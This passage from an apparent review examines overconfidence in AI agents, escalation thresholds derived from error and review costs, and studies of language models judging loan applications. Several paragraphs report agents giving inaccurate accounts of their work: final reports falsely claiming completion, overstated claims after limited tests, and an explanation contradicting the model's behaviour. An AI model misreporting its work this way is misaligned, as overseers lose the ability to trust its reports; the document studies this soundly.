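The experiment mainly tested whether agents would ask about unclear requests. Half of the tasks in two of the benchmarks left out a detail, such as the colour of a shirt. With the simplest prompt, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on only 8.5% of the incomplete shopping requests.

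A second prompt had the agent rate separately how incomplete the request was, and required it to ask when the rating was high. The share of incomplete shopping requests on which GLM-4.7, an open model, asked a question rose from about 30% to 83%, but GPT-5.1 reached only 10.5%. Average task success across all models and benchmarks fell from 28.6% to 27.0%, perhaps because the models spent more of their reasoning on the ratings.

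Confidence at the end of a task can be much more informative than Kaddour's coding results suggest. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five open models for their confidence at every step of difficult research questions, many of which took 20 or 30 steps. At the final step, the average AUROC was 0.85. But halfway through, no measure of uncertainty exceeded 0.60, and even 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70.

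Part of the reason seems to be that research agents often switch from one line of search to another. On one benchmark, 87% of runs included at least one switch, and the average was 8.5 per run. An agent looking for a headmaster who later became an ambassador reported confidence of 70%, 65%, 60% and 55% as it tried different searches, then 85% when it opened the right person's page. The early figures were for searches it soon gave up. Before the last switch in a run, confidence had almost no correlation with success, but five steps after it the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5.

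The contrast with coding may arise because a research agent can often confirm that a candidate answer fits every clue in the question, while Kaddour's reviewers had to judge code without running it. A code change can look right and still fail in a case nobody has examined. The two studies also used different models and questions, so the difference in checking is only a plausible explanation.

Task length is also hard to separate from difficulty. On the short questions in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.141, compared with 0.37 for its ordinary reviews of finished code. But it answered about 75% of the short questions correctly and solved only 27% of the coding tasks, and an agent that is usually wrong has much more room to be overconfident.

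### Newer models

Newer releases have replaced all three models in Kaddour's study. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic has released Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and Google has released Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.1, the only closed model in the clarification study, is even older. Rabanser's study includes GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which also have successors.

There is less evidence on later models, and the results vary by model. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports preliminary tests in which agents had to rebuild a program without seeing its source code and estimate their own scores. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its score, while Opus 5 underestimated its own by more than ten points. The agents estimated test scores rather than probabilities of success, so these results aren't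 directly comparable with Kaddour's figures. The paper's main experiments, which include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, test how well agents judge time.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six models questions about a folder of financial documents. GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated. On an easier chart-reading quiz, GPT-5.6 Sol also stated about 98% and was right 97% of the time, so its confidence hardly changed when the work became harder. The study has a single author at a company and only 41 document questions, and some of its conclusions depend on the grading method, so it deserves less weight than the larger studies.

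Smaller models seem to be more overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting them. On one benchmark, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder benchmark, all three models lowered their predictions, but the gaps were still two or three points larger. A deployer that switches to a smaller model to save money shouldn't assume that its confidence is as reliable as the larger model's.

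Overconfidence also appears in agents' final reports. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents, then compared their reports with the record of what they had done. The record contradicted nine reports, and in all nine the agent claimed that the work was complete. It contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The numbers are small, but they suggest that agents' reports of failure are more reliable than their reports of success.

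### Why are agents overconfident?

Researchers have proposed several causes, but no experiment has settled how much each contributes. One, suggested by the clarification study, is that an agent becomes committed to its own plan and then defends it. Kaddour and colleagues tested a related idea on 25 tasks by having models review changes written by a different model. Both models were overconfident about their own changes and each other's. GPT gave its own changes an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. GPT's higher rating of its own changes may partly reflect their quality, since its success rate on the full set of tasks was 13 points higher than Gemini's.

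Commitment also can't explain why agents are overconfident before they start. Kaddour's agents gave average estimates of 64% to 99% before they had a plan to defend, and the models in *Blind Spots* were overconfident after reading only the task description. Commitment may increase overconfidence later on, but something else must cause it at the start.

Another possible cause is that a model's output looks plausible even when it is wrong. Kaddour and colleagues think that a tidy, sensible-looking change reassures the reviewer, as in the failed dark-mode task. The better results from looking for bugs fit this explanation, but the changes in average confidence fit it less well. If plausible code were the main cause, confidence should rise once the reviewer sees it, but GPT's rose by only about three points, Claude's fell by about three and Gemini's fell by 22. Plausible output may better explain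 why reviewers can't tell good changes from bad ones than why their estimates are so high overall.

Running tests doesn't eliminate overconfidence, because an agent can infer too much from a passing test. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found 235 claims that overstated what an agent had achieved, 69.3% of all the unfaithful claims it identified. In 56 of them, the agent had completed one step or passed a limited check and inferred that something beyond it also worked. In another case, an agent passed 225 tests and reported that it was done. The tests were evidence that the code worked, but they could not show that the agent had put it on a new branch instead of the one the requested change was using.

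The growing record of a long task might also inflate an agent's confidence. The survey by Oh and colleagues, quoted in the clarification study, describes agents' stated confidence as rising and becoming less reliable as their context grows. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. In Kaddour's study, however, confidence fell during the work. In the research tasks, confidence at the end of successful runs was 15 points above its average earlier in the run, and at the end of failed runs it was 6 points below.

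Some of this disagreement may come from how researchers ask the question. Kaddour's prompt told a separate agent to consider whether the approach was sound and to look for signs of confusion, which encourages doubt. An agent that rates its own progress without such a prompt may see each completed step as a reason for optimism. Researchers could test this by asking the same model both questions about the same runs. Until someone does, a longer context is a weak explanation for overconfidence in general.

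The remaining possible cause is training. Rewarding a model for completing tasks while ignoring the confidence it states does little to teach it when to express doubt. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether ordinary training causes overconfidence in agents. There is indirect evidence that training can reduce it, though that doesn't prove training caused it. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a small agent for stating confidence that matched its eventual results, and its confidence became a useful early warning of failure without any loss in task success. Rabanser and colleagues also think that later stages of training probably explain why newer models are better calibrated.

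Agents may also be overconfident because they usually start each task with no memory of how they did on earlier ones. When Barkan and colleagues let models see their past failures, some became less overconfident and made better decisions, but others did not change. The models' choices were roughly rational given the chances of success they stated, so their mistakes came mainly from those estimates.

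### When agents are underconfident

Agents sometimes underestimate themselves. Three quarters of the way through its coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 gave itself a 17% chance of success when the true rate was 27%. When it reviewed the finished changes from the same attempts, its average estimate was 61%, which was far too high. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model in Rabanser's study that was consistently underconfident on GAIA, but it was still overconfident on the airline tasks.

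Some underconfidence appears where an agent is so accurate that it has little room to be overconfident. On Sánchez's chart quiz, Claude Fable 5 stated an average confidence of 89% and was right 97% of the time. Opus 5, which underrated its programs, reached 96.8% accuracy on its first attempt in one of the preliminary *AgentTime* experiments. An agent at that level can overestimate itself by at most about three points.

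In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's main experiments, agents also usually overestimated how long tasks would take, whereas people tend to underestimate this when planning. In an earlier test, GPT-5.5 predicted an average of 72 minutes for work that took it 17.5. It also overrated the quality of that kind of work, so a general tendency toward optimism doesn't explain its errors.

These exceptions make a fixed discount risky. Subtracting 30 points from every estimate would have improved the estimates Claude Opus 4.5 made when reviewing finished code, but it would have cut its estimates near the end of the work to almost zero.

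## How sure should an agent be before it acts alone?

How much an error in an agent's confidence matters depends on the decisions it changes. An agent should act alone when the likely harm from its mistakes is smaller than the burden of having a person check its work. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use this comparison to derive an escalation threshold, the confidence level below which an agent must refer the decision to a person.

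Their model has two costs. Escalating costs c_l, which covers the reviewer's time and effort. Acting costs nothing if the decision is right and c_w if it is wrong, where c_w is larger than c_l. If p is the probability that the decision is right, acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average. The agent should therefore act when

(1 − p) × c_w < c_l

Dividing by c_w and rearranging gives

p > 1 − c_l / c_w

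The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. When p is exactly at the threshold, acting and escalating have the same expected cost, and in this model the agent acts. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 75% if a mistake costs four times as much as a review, 95% at 20 times, and 99% at 100 times.

The rule is much older than language models. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) attributes it to Chow, who published it in 1970 for programs that sort cases into categories and can set doubtful ones aside. Such a program only needs to know whether its chance of being right is above the threshold, not the exact probability. If the threshold is 80%, the program will categorize the case whether that chance is 88% or 96%.

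### The cost of overconfidence

An agent can only compare the threshold with its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. Suppose its confidence is always m points too high. With a threshold of 95%, it escalates only when p + m is below 95%, so its overconfidence lowers the effective threshold to 95% − m. If m is 10, the agent acts on any decision with at least an 85% chance of being right. At 85%, acting costs on average three times as much as a review.

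DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of a constant bias, whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident. Raising the threshold slightly from some level t sends the cases at t to review, which costs c_l each and saves (1 − t) × c_w on average. The saving is larger than the cost below the correct threshold and smaller above it, so moving the threshold further from the correct one in either direction raises the expected cost. This assumes that there are cases at every level of p. If none lie between the correct threshold and the effective one, the bias changes no decisions and adds no expected cost.

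For the imaginary lender, an officer's review costs $50 and a wrong decision costs $1,000, so the confidence threshold for acting alone is 1 − 50/1,000 = 95%. The agent states exactly 95% confidence on 600 of its 1,000 decisions, so it makes those without review and escalates the other 400.

| Stated confidence | Decisions | What the agent does | Cost if the confidence were right | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
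| 95% | 600 | Acts | $30,000 | $96,000 |
| 80% | 300 | Escalates | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| 60% | 100 | Escalates | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| All | 1,000 | | $50,000 | $116,000 |

Only 84% of the 600 decisions are correct, so 96 are wrong and cost the lender $96,000. Reviewing the other 400 files costs $20,000, for a total of $116,000. Having officers review all 1,000 files would have cost $50,000. The escalation rule still prevents some losses, since an agent that decided all 1,000 files alone would have made 209 mistakes, costing the lender $209,000.

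At 95% confidence, the expected cost of a mistake is $50, the same as the cost of a review. So even if the lender had believed the agent's figures, it couldn't have expected to save money by letting the agent act, and it risked losing money if the agent was overconfident.

When the agent's confidence is corrected to match its accuracy, none of its three groups of decisions reaches 95%. The cheapest policy is then for officers to review every file, so the agent decides nothing alone.

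Letting the agent act alone on its most confident group would save money only if a review cost more than $160 or a mistake cost less than about $310. The group's accuracy falls well short of the required level, even allowing for its three-point margin of error. The agent would need better discrimination, so that it could pick out a group of files on which it is actually right 95% of the time.

Underconfidence would have cost less. An agent that escalates a decision it should have made wastes at most the $50 cost of a review, but if it acts when it should have escalated, it can lose up to $950 more than the review would have cost.

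### Why calibration error is a poor guide to cost

Miscalibration costs money only when it changes what the agent does. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that the loss arises only where stated confidence and actual accuracy fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and that it is then proportional to the distance between the accuracy and the threshold. The proof concerns a choice between two predictions, but the same arithmetic applies to a choice between acting and escalating. For the lender's top group, the distance is 11 points, so the lender loses 0.11 × $1,000 = $110 per decision. Over 600 decisions this comes to $66,000, which is the difference between $116,000 and $50,000. The agent is also overconfident by five points in its 80% group, but that costs nothing because officers should review those files anyway.

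A deployer can therefore avoid the loss by moving the cut-off to the stated confidence at which the agent's accuracy reaches the threshold, without changing the agent's confidence figures. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that this works as well as recalibration if accuracy never falls as confidence rises. At the lender, no stated confidence corresponds to 95% accuracy, so moving the cut-off also sends every file to an officer.

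A test of the cost estimate covered six models that detect hate speech, 14 datasets and 11 thresholds. The estimate closely tracked how much recalibration improved decisions (r² = 0.88), while expected calibration error (ECE) had very little correlation with the improvement. This is because ECE counts every gap between confidence and accuracy, including gaps that don't affect any decision. The same reason applies to agents, although the models tested were conventional classifiers.

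ECE can still give a rough idea of how much miscalibration could cost. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) shows that the extra cost per decision is at most the cost of an error multiplied by the average distance between the agent's estimate and the true probability. If every file in a group has the same chance of being right, this distance equals the ECE. The lender's ECE of 0.083 then gives a limit of $83 per decision, or $83,000 in total. The actual loss is $17,000 lower because the gaps in the 80% and 60% groups don't change any decisions.

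A low ECE doesn't prove that an agent is safe to act alone. If the lender's agent stated 79.1% confidence on every file, its ECE would be zero. But with a threshold of 75%, it would act on all 1,000 files, including the 100 on which it is right only 62% of the time.

Shaikh also simulated what happens when failures look like successes. Without any such cases, 95.2% of final answers were correct. When 30% of the cases that the agent would get wrong produced the same signals as its successes, accuracy fell to 85.7%. The agent also escalated only 37% of cases, down from 47%, even though its work had become less trustworthy. Because Shaikh chose how the simulated signals behaved, the figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how much accuracy a real agent would lose.

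### What the calculation leaves out

The formula covers one decision between two options. An agent on a long task can hand over at any step, and the right threshold changes as it works. Handing over early saves the resources that the remaining steps would use, but continuing may reveal whether the work is going well. In a simulated task of 40 steps, Shaikh found that the best threshold was only 2% to 8% during the work and rose to 75% at the end. Under a simpler rule that ignored the value of waiting, the agent handed over 62% of cases at the first step.

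Such low thresholds only make sense when mistakes do no harm until the end of the task. If the lender's agent sends money at step ten, it needs to meet the full threshold then.

Errors can also spread from one action to the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the cost of a review with the expected harm from an unreviewed action, treating all actions alike. It is best to review either everything or nothing if errors don't spread, but reviewing only some actions can be best if they do. In one example, the harm per action is about a third of the cost of a review, and the agent should take 78% of its actions without review. When the harm rises to 80% of the cost of a review, that share falls to 8%.

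The formula also assumes that reviewers make no errors. The lender's figures include this assumption because they count the officer's decision as correct. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) shows that if some errors remain after review, the threshold falls by the share that remains.

The two costs are rarely as certain as $50 and $1,000. For a content moderation system, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) calculated the cost of review by multiplying reviewers' time by their hourly rate. It calculated the cost of errors by projecting how much business would be lost when undetected mistakes drive customers away. A deployer can check the review cost against its payroll, but the error cost depends on a forecast of customer behavior.

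Even the cost of a review can depend on the workload. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers' work as a queue, where time spent on one case delays all the others. As the delay becomes more expensive, fewer cases are worth reviewing. If a lender sent every file to its officers, a review might therefore cost more than $50.

Some deployers will know how many cases they can review but not what a further delay would cost. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method by Pietraszek that limits the share of cases set aside. At the lender, a limit of 400 reviews would send officers the files rated at 80% and 60%. With this method, the deployer sets a fixed capacity instead of a price per review, but still needs to know how the costs of different errors compare.

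Besides money, a cost can be wasted time or the severity of an illness, as Elkan (2001) notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. But the calculation requires measuring the harm and the review on the same scale, which is hard for some harms. Very large harms also require accuracy that is difficult to demonstrate. If a mistake cost $50,000, the lender's threshold would be 99.9%, and establishing that accuracy would take nearly 3,000 correct decisions in a row, compared with 299 for 99%.

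### Wrong approvals and wrong rejections

The lender assigns a cost of $1,000 to every mistake, but wrongly approving a loan and wrongly rejecting one cost different amounts. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives a deliberately simple account of a bank's profit, in which a repaid loan earns the interest, a default loses the whole amount lent, and a rejected application earns nothing. Under these assumptions, a wrong approval costs the amount of the loan, and a wrong rejection costs the interest the bank would have earned.

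Each type of decision then needs its own threshold. The agent should approve alone only if its chance of being right is above 1 − c_l divided by the cost of a wrong approval, and reject alone only if it is above 1 − c_l divided by the cost of a wrong rejection. Between the two, it should escalate. With total interest of 10% and a $50 review, the thresholds are:

| Loan | Threshold to approve alone | Threshold to reject alone |
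|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| $10,000 | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| $50,000 | 99.9% | 99.0% |

*A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas for a more general situation, in which the cost of setting a case aside also depends on the true answer.

Using one threshold for all loans is also a simplification. *Example Dependent Cost Sensitive Logistic Regression for Credit Scoring* criticises using a constant cost because loans differ in amount, length and interest rate. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) explains that a separate threshold for each case solves this. The lender would then need to check the agent's accuracy separately for approvals and rejections, and perhaps for small and large loans. Each group would contain fewer past decisions.

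It is also easy to make mistakes when assigning costs to both errors. Elkan discusses a well-known German credit dataset that assigns a cost of 5 to approving a bad customer, 1 to rejecting a good one and 0 to the other two outcomes. But a rejected applicant brings in no money either way, so both rejections should cost the same. The dataset counts profit the bank never earned as a cost, alongside money it actually lost. This mistake doesn't change which applicants the bank should approve, since the difference between approving and rejecting a good customer is still 1. It does distort comparisons between months with different applicants, because a month in which every approved customer repays appears to earn nothing.

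If the agent's rejections are as accurate as its decisions overall (84% in the top group and 75% in the next), the thresholds for the $1,500 loan would let it reject small applications on its own in both groups but approve them in neither. Its first authority would be to turn people down, which is troubling because repayment records can't reveal mistaken rejections.

This happens because the calculation counts only the lender's losses. An applicant who is refused money for a car repair may lose a job. If a wrong rejection costs the applicant $1,000 and the lender $150 in interest, the threshold for rejecting alone rises from 66.7% to 95.7%. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) argues that the loss is greater for a poor applicant than for an equally qualified rich one, because an extra dollar matters more to someone who has less. A lender that accepted this argument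 would require more certainty before letting an agent reject low-income applicants.

Wrong approvals can hurt applicants too. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models the bank's profit separately from the borrower's credit score, which rises after repayment and falls after a default. The main model assumes that a rejected applicant's score stays the same, though the paper also shows how to include a change. A lender that adopted the main model would count damage to the borrower's credit as part of the harm from a wrong approval, but it would still need to add the harm to an applicant it wrongly rejected.

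## Are agents overconfident when they decide on loans?

An escalation threshold protects a lender only if the agent's estimate of its own accuracy is close to the truth. On loan decisions, agents often misjudge their accuracy, and they err in both directions. Some models overrate themselves on almost every kind of case, while others are right far more often than their behaviour implies. Whether an agent is overconfident also depends on what counts as a correct decision, since predicting what a lender approved is a different task from predicting who will repay.

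The most direct evidence comes from DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who tested eight language models on records of real decisions. They used a smaller and a larger model from each of four families: OpenAI's GPT-5, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Meta's Llama and Mistral's models. The models predicted whether a lender approved an application, whether a hotel guest kept a booking, whether readers judged a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher.

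The models read short descriptions of a sample of 10,000 accepted and 10,000 rejected loan applications from LendingClub. In one example, the applicant wanted $12,000 to consolidate debt and had five years in a job, a debt-to-income ratio of 14.3% and a credit score of 712.

### Working out confidence from behaviour

In each test, the model first explained its reasoning in one sentence and predicted approval or rejection. It then saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred the model's confidence from how often it escalated, rather than asking it for a percentage.

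To infer the model's self-estimated accuracy, the researchers first measured how often it escalated at known levels of accuracy. They gave the model a hint from a decision tree, a simple statistical model that sorts cases by their features. A hint might be that LendingClub approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The percentage differed between groups of applicants, so the results formed a curve of escalation rate against accuracy. The researchers then removed the hint and measured the escalation rate again. The model's self-estimated accuracy was the point on the curve with that same escalation rate.

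Suppose a model escalates 40% of cases when the hint is 80% accurate and 20% when it is 90% accurate. If it escalates 30% of cases with no hint, its self-estimated accuracy is about 85%. If only 75% of its predictions are correct, it is overconfident by about ten percentage points.

This method measures what a model does with its uncertainty, which matters more to a deployer than the number it would state. But it assumes that a model without a hint behaves as it would with a hint that matched its own belief. Removing the hint could itself change the model's behaviour, for example by making it cautious because it has less information. Some of the curves also rose where they should have fallen, so one escalation rate could match more than one accuracy. Where a curve is nearly flat, a small change in the escalation rate corresponds to a large change in estimated accuracy.

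The result is an average for a group of cases, so it can show that a model is overconfident about applicants with high credit scores, but not whether it is less confident about the particular applications it gets wrong.

### Most models overrated themselves, but not all

Models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of the 304 combinations of a model and a group of cases, or 66%. If models had no tendency to overestimate or underestimate, the share would be near half. The 66% counts a gap of one point the same as a gap of 40, so it shows how common overconfidence was but not how severe.

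Qwen3.5-9B, Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 4 Maverick were overconfident on 75% to 92% of their groups, while Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were underconfident on most of theirs. The models were about equally accurate, with averages from 75% to 80%, but their average estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%.

A model's confidence did not determine how cautious it was. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also estimated each model's implied threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half of its cases. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for the larger Qwen model and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3.3 70B it was over 100%, an impossible accuracy that results from extending a straight line beyond the data. On the fitted line, both models would escalate more than half of their cases even with a hint that was always right.

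Mixtral had the highest average self-estimate (97%) but often escalated, because its implied threshold for acting alone was even higher. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate was 80%, very close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it tended to act alone even when it put its chance of being right only slightly above 50%. GPT-5-mini would therefore be the more dangerous of the two to leave unsupervised for the imaginary lender, whose threshold is 95%, despite its more accurate average self-estimate. Neither model's threshold was wrong in the experiment, since the models didn't yet know how bad a mistake would be.

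A larger model wasn't reliably more cautious or better calibrated than a smaller one from the same family. A lender that upgrades its model would therefore have to measure the model's confidence and threshold again.

### The loan results

GPT-5-mini's estimates of its own accuracy are close on average because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. It underestimated its accuracy by 38 points on one group of LendingClub applications and overestimated it by 27 points on one group of Wikipedia comments. A lender using the model would have paid officers to check many loan decisions that it was getting right.

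Qwen3.5-9B erred the other way. Its gaps across all the groups ranged from two points of underconfidence to 41 points of overconfidence, so it can't have been underconfident by more than two points on any group of loans. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju plot the other models' loan results but don't give the gaps as numbers. Still, the results for these two models show that language models aren't always overconfident when they judge loan applications. It depends on the model and, for GPT-5-mini, on the kind of application.

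One possible reason for the 38-point gap is that LendingClub followed fairly strict rules, such as issuing no loans below a credit score of 660 in Mansouri's 2012 data. Rejections below that cut-off are easy to predict, but low confidence is reasonable in a model without that information. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

The applications were also split evenly between accepted and rejected, whereas LendingClub rejected most applicants. If a model predicts one outcome better than the other, its accuracy would be different on LendingClub's actual mix of applications, and so would its overconfidence.

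The bigger limitation is that the experiment counted an answer as correct if it matched LendingClub's past decision, whether or not the borrower later repaid. The results therefore measure how well models estimate their ability to imitate a lender. That is useful to a lender that wants an agent to apply its existing policy, but it is little evidence of whether the agent can estimate how good its loans are.

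### Can instructions or training fix the choice?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tried several ways to improve the escalation decisions of Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-mini. In one, they told the model that acting on a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% accuracy the correct threshold for acting. In another, they let it reason at greater length. They counted a choice as correct if the model escalated when the accuracy for that group was below 75% and acted when it was above.

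| Correct escalation choices, all domains | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and cost wording | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, cost wording and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither change alone did much for Qwen3.5-9B. More reasoning improved its predictions but also made it escalate less, so it acted on too many doubtful cases. The two changes together raised its score by almost 17 points, probably because it needed the reasoning to use the cost wording. GPT-5-mini benefited from each change separately. Its lowest reasoning setting still allows some reasoning, which may explain why the cost wording helped on its own.

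Even with both changes, Qwen got about one choice in five wrong, and GPT-5-mini about one in eight. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition instead of 250, so their results are less precise.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples, worked much better. The examples taught Qwen3.5-9B to copy the accuracy from the hint, work out the error rate, multiply it by the cost of a mistake and compare the result with the cost of escalating. If the accuracy is 91% and a mistake costs 20 times as much as escalating, the expected cost of acting is 0.09 × 20 = 1.8 times the cost of escalating, so the model should escalate. After this training, it chose correctly in every LendingClub test, across six cost ratios from 2 to 50 and three wordings of the costs. It did equally well on the film ratings, which were not in its training examples.

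Without the hint, the share of correct choices on LendingClub fell to 84.0%. The model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly.

Even the 84% figure overstates how well the model did. With any accuracy estimate between 75% and 85%, the model should act on every application when a mistake costs two or four times as much as a review, and escalate every application when it costs eight times as much or more. Many of those choices are correct because the cost of a mistake is so low or so high that the exact accuracy doesn't matter. At a ratio of four, where it does matter, only 48% to 68% of the choices were correct on the loan and hotel data.

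The training therefore taught the model to use an accuracy figure but not to produce one. A lender would have to supply a reliable figure for each group of applications, and a lender that already had those figures could apply the threshold with ordinary software instead of a language model.

### Predicting who will repay

Studies of repayment usually ask a model for the probability that a borrower will default, rather than its confidence in a decision. An error in one measure can look quite different in the other.

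A model that overestimates the risk of default can be either underconfident or overconfident in its predictions. Suppose 10% of borrowers default. If the model gives every applicant a 40% risk, it predicts with 60% confidence that each will repay and is right 90% of the time, so it is underconfident by 30 points. If it gives every applicant a 70% risk, it predicts with 70% confidence that each will default and is right 10% of the time, so it is overconfident by 60 points.

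Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues found that this kind of error was common when they tested four models on 31 datasets in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025). They gave the models a description of each case, but no examples with known outcomes ("zero-shot"), and used the probability of the answer token as the risk score. On many of the datasets, the scores were consistently too high or too low. Ren and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on census data, which found that models' scores were too close to 0 or 1.

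One dataset was the German credit records whose cost figures Elkan criticised. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC of the risk scores. AUROC here measures how well a model ranks applicants by risk, not how well its confidence separates its right decisions from its wrong ones.

| German credit data | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.496 | 0.335 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.450 | 0.468 |
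| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.459 | 0.446 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.444 | 0.208 |

None of the models ranked the applicants better than chance. GPT-4o-mini's median AUROC across all 31 datasets was 0.72 and its median ECE was 0.24, so it did unusually badly on credit. Three of the four AUROCs are far enough below 0.5 to suggest that something in the data misled the models, such as a feature that means the opposite of what it seems to mean. Mistral-7B had the lowest ECE but also the lowest AUROC, so its better calibration would not have helped a lender choose between applicants.

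These calibration errors are large, but they could reflect either overconfidence or underconfidence. They are evidence that models' credit probabilities can be badly wrong, but not that models are overconfident about credit.

Ren and colleagues also looked for signs of poor performance that a lender could check without waiting years for loan outcomes. The best sign was a narrow spread of scores. Models that gave nearly everyone the same score tended to rank cases poorly, and for GPT-4o the spread explained about 60% of the variation in AUROC between datasets. A model's own prediction of how well it would do was a weaker guide for GPT-4o and almost useless for the smaller models. Success on a related question was also a weak guide. For GPT-4o-mini, only 19% of the variation in AUROC was between datasets, and the rest was between questions about the same data, so a model that can predict an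 applicant's income from the rest of the file may still be poor at predicting default.

### How conventional credit models compare

Lenders' existing statistical models for predicting default generally rank borrowers better than language models do when there are enough past loans to learn from. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on about 396,000 LendingClub loans with known repayment outcomes. LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, was trained on 80% of the loans and had an AUROC of 0.73 on the rest. Three small language models that had seen no past outcomes scored 0.67 (Gemma-2-9B), 0.65 (Llama-3.1-8B) and 0.61 (Qwen-2.5-7B). Combining LightGBM with Gemma lowered the AUROC from LightGBM's 0.73 to 0.70.

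The loan descriptions in this test included LendingClub's own risk grade, from A to G. This grade was the most influential feature for all three language models, so they were partly repeating the lender's assessment.

AlMarri and colleagues also asked each model to explain its estimates. Gemma's explanation was that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely, but its estimates of repayment tended to be higher when the ratio was high. The explanation would have misled a loan officer about how the model reached its estimate. A sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the estimate it accompanies is sound.

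More recent work found a similar result with a different kind of model. Jev, from TypeSafe AI, takes a description and a yes/no question and returns the probability of "yes" instead of writing a reply. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it in *JevRisk* to score applicants at LendingClub and Home Credit, a consumer lender. Ordinary code first checked each file for warning signs, such as late payments or several new loans in the past year. Jev then judged the applicant, taking those findings into account. Unlike AlMarri's study, this one left out credit scores and LendingClub's grades.

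At Home Credit, a bad outcome meant the borrower had payment difficulties, which happened with 8.07% of loans. At LendingClub, it meant the loan defaulted or the lender wrote it off. The LendingClub test used loans from 2015, and the conventional models were trained on loans from 2013 and 2014.

| Method | Past outcomes used | AUROC, Home Credit | AUROC, LendingClub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting warning signs | None | 0.587 | 0.574 |
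| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 0.617 | 0.605 |
| Jev | None | 0.628 | 0.651 |
| Logistic regression | 1,000 | 0.640 | 0.629 |
| Logistic regression | 3,000 | 0.673 | 0.653 |
| Logistic regression | All available | 0.714 | 0.681 |
| Boosted decision trees | All available | 0.720 | 0.678 |

Jev did about as well as logistic regression, the standard method in credit scoring, when the regression was trained on 1,000 past outcomes at Home Credit or 3,000 at LendingClub. Jev could therefore be useful to a new lender with few records. But an established lender would do better with its conventional model, which was trained on 61,694 past outcomes at Home Credit and 262,992 at LendingClub.

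None of the methods was good at finding bad loans. If Home Credit reviewed the 10% of applicants with the highest Jev scores, it would find about 20% of those who later had payment difficulties. It would find about 28% using logistic regression trained on all the available data, and 10% by choosing applicants at random.

Giving Jev the raw credit records, without the summary or the warning signs, lowered its AUROC at Home Credit from 0.628 to 0.604. This suggests that an agent may judge applicants less well when it has to gather and add up the figures itself.

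Neither AlMarri nor Yang and colleagues report calibration figures, and AUROC alone can't show whether the models were overconfident. The final JevRisk score is the product of Jev's answers to two questions, one about the applicant and one about the applicant's occupation, and isn't meant to be a probability. For a 53-year-old labourer who later had difficulty repaying, Jev gave a 52% chance of difficulty and a figure of 36% for the occupation, resulting in a score of 0.187. A lender could use that score to decide whose file to read first, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a 19% risk of default or compare it with an escalation threshold.

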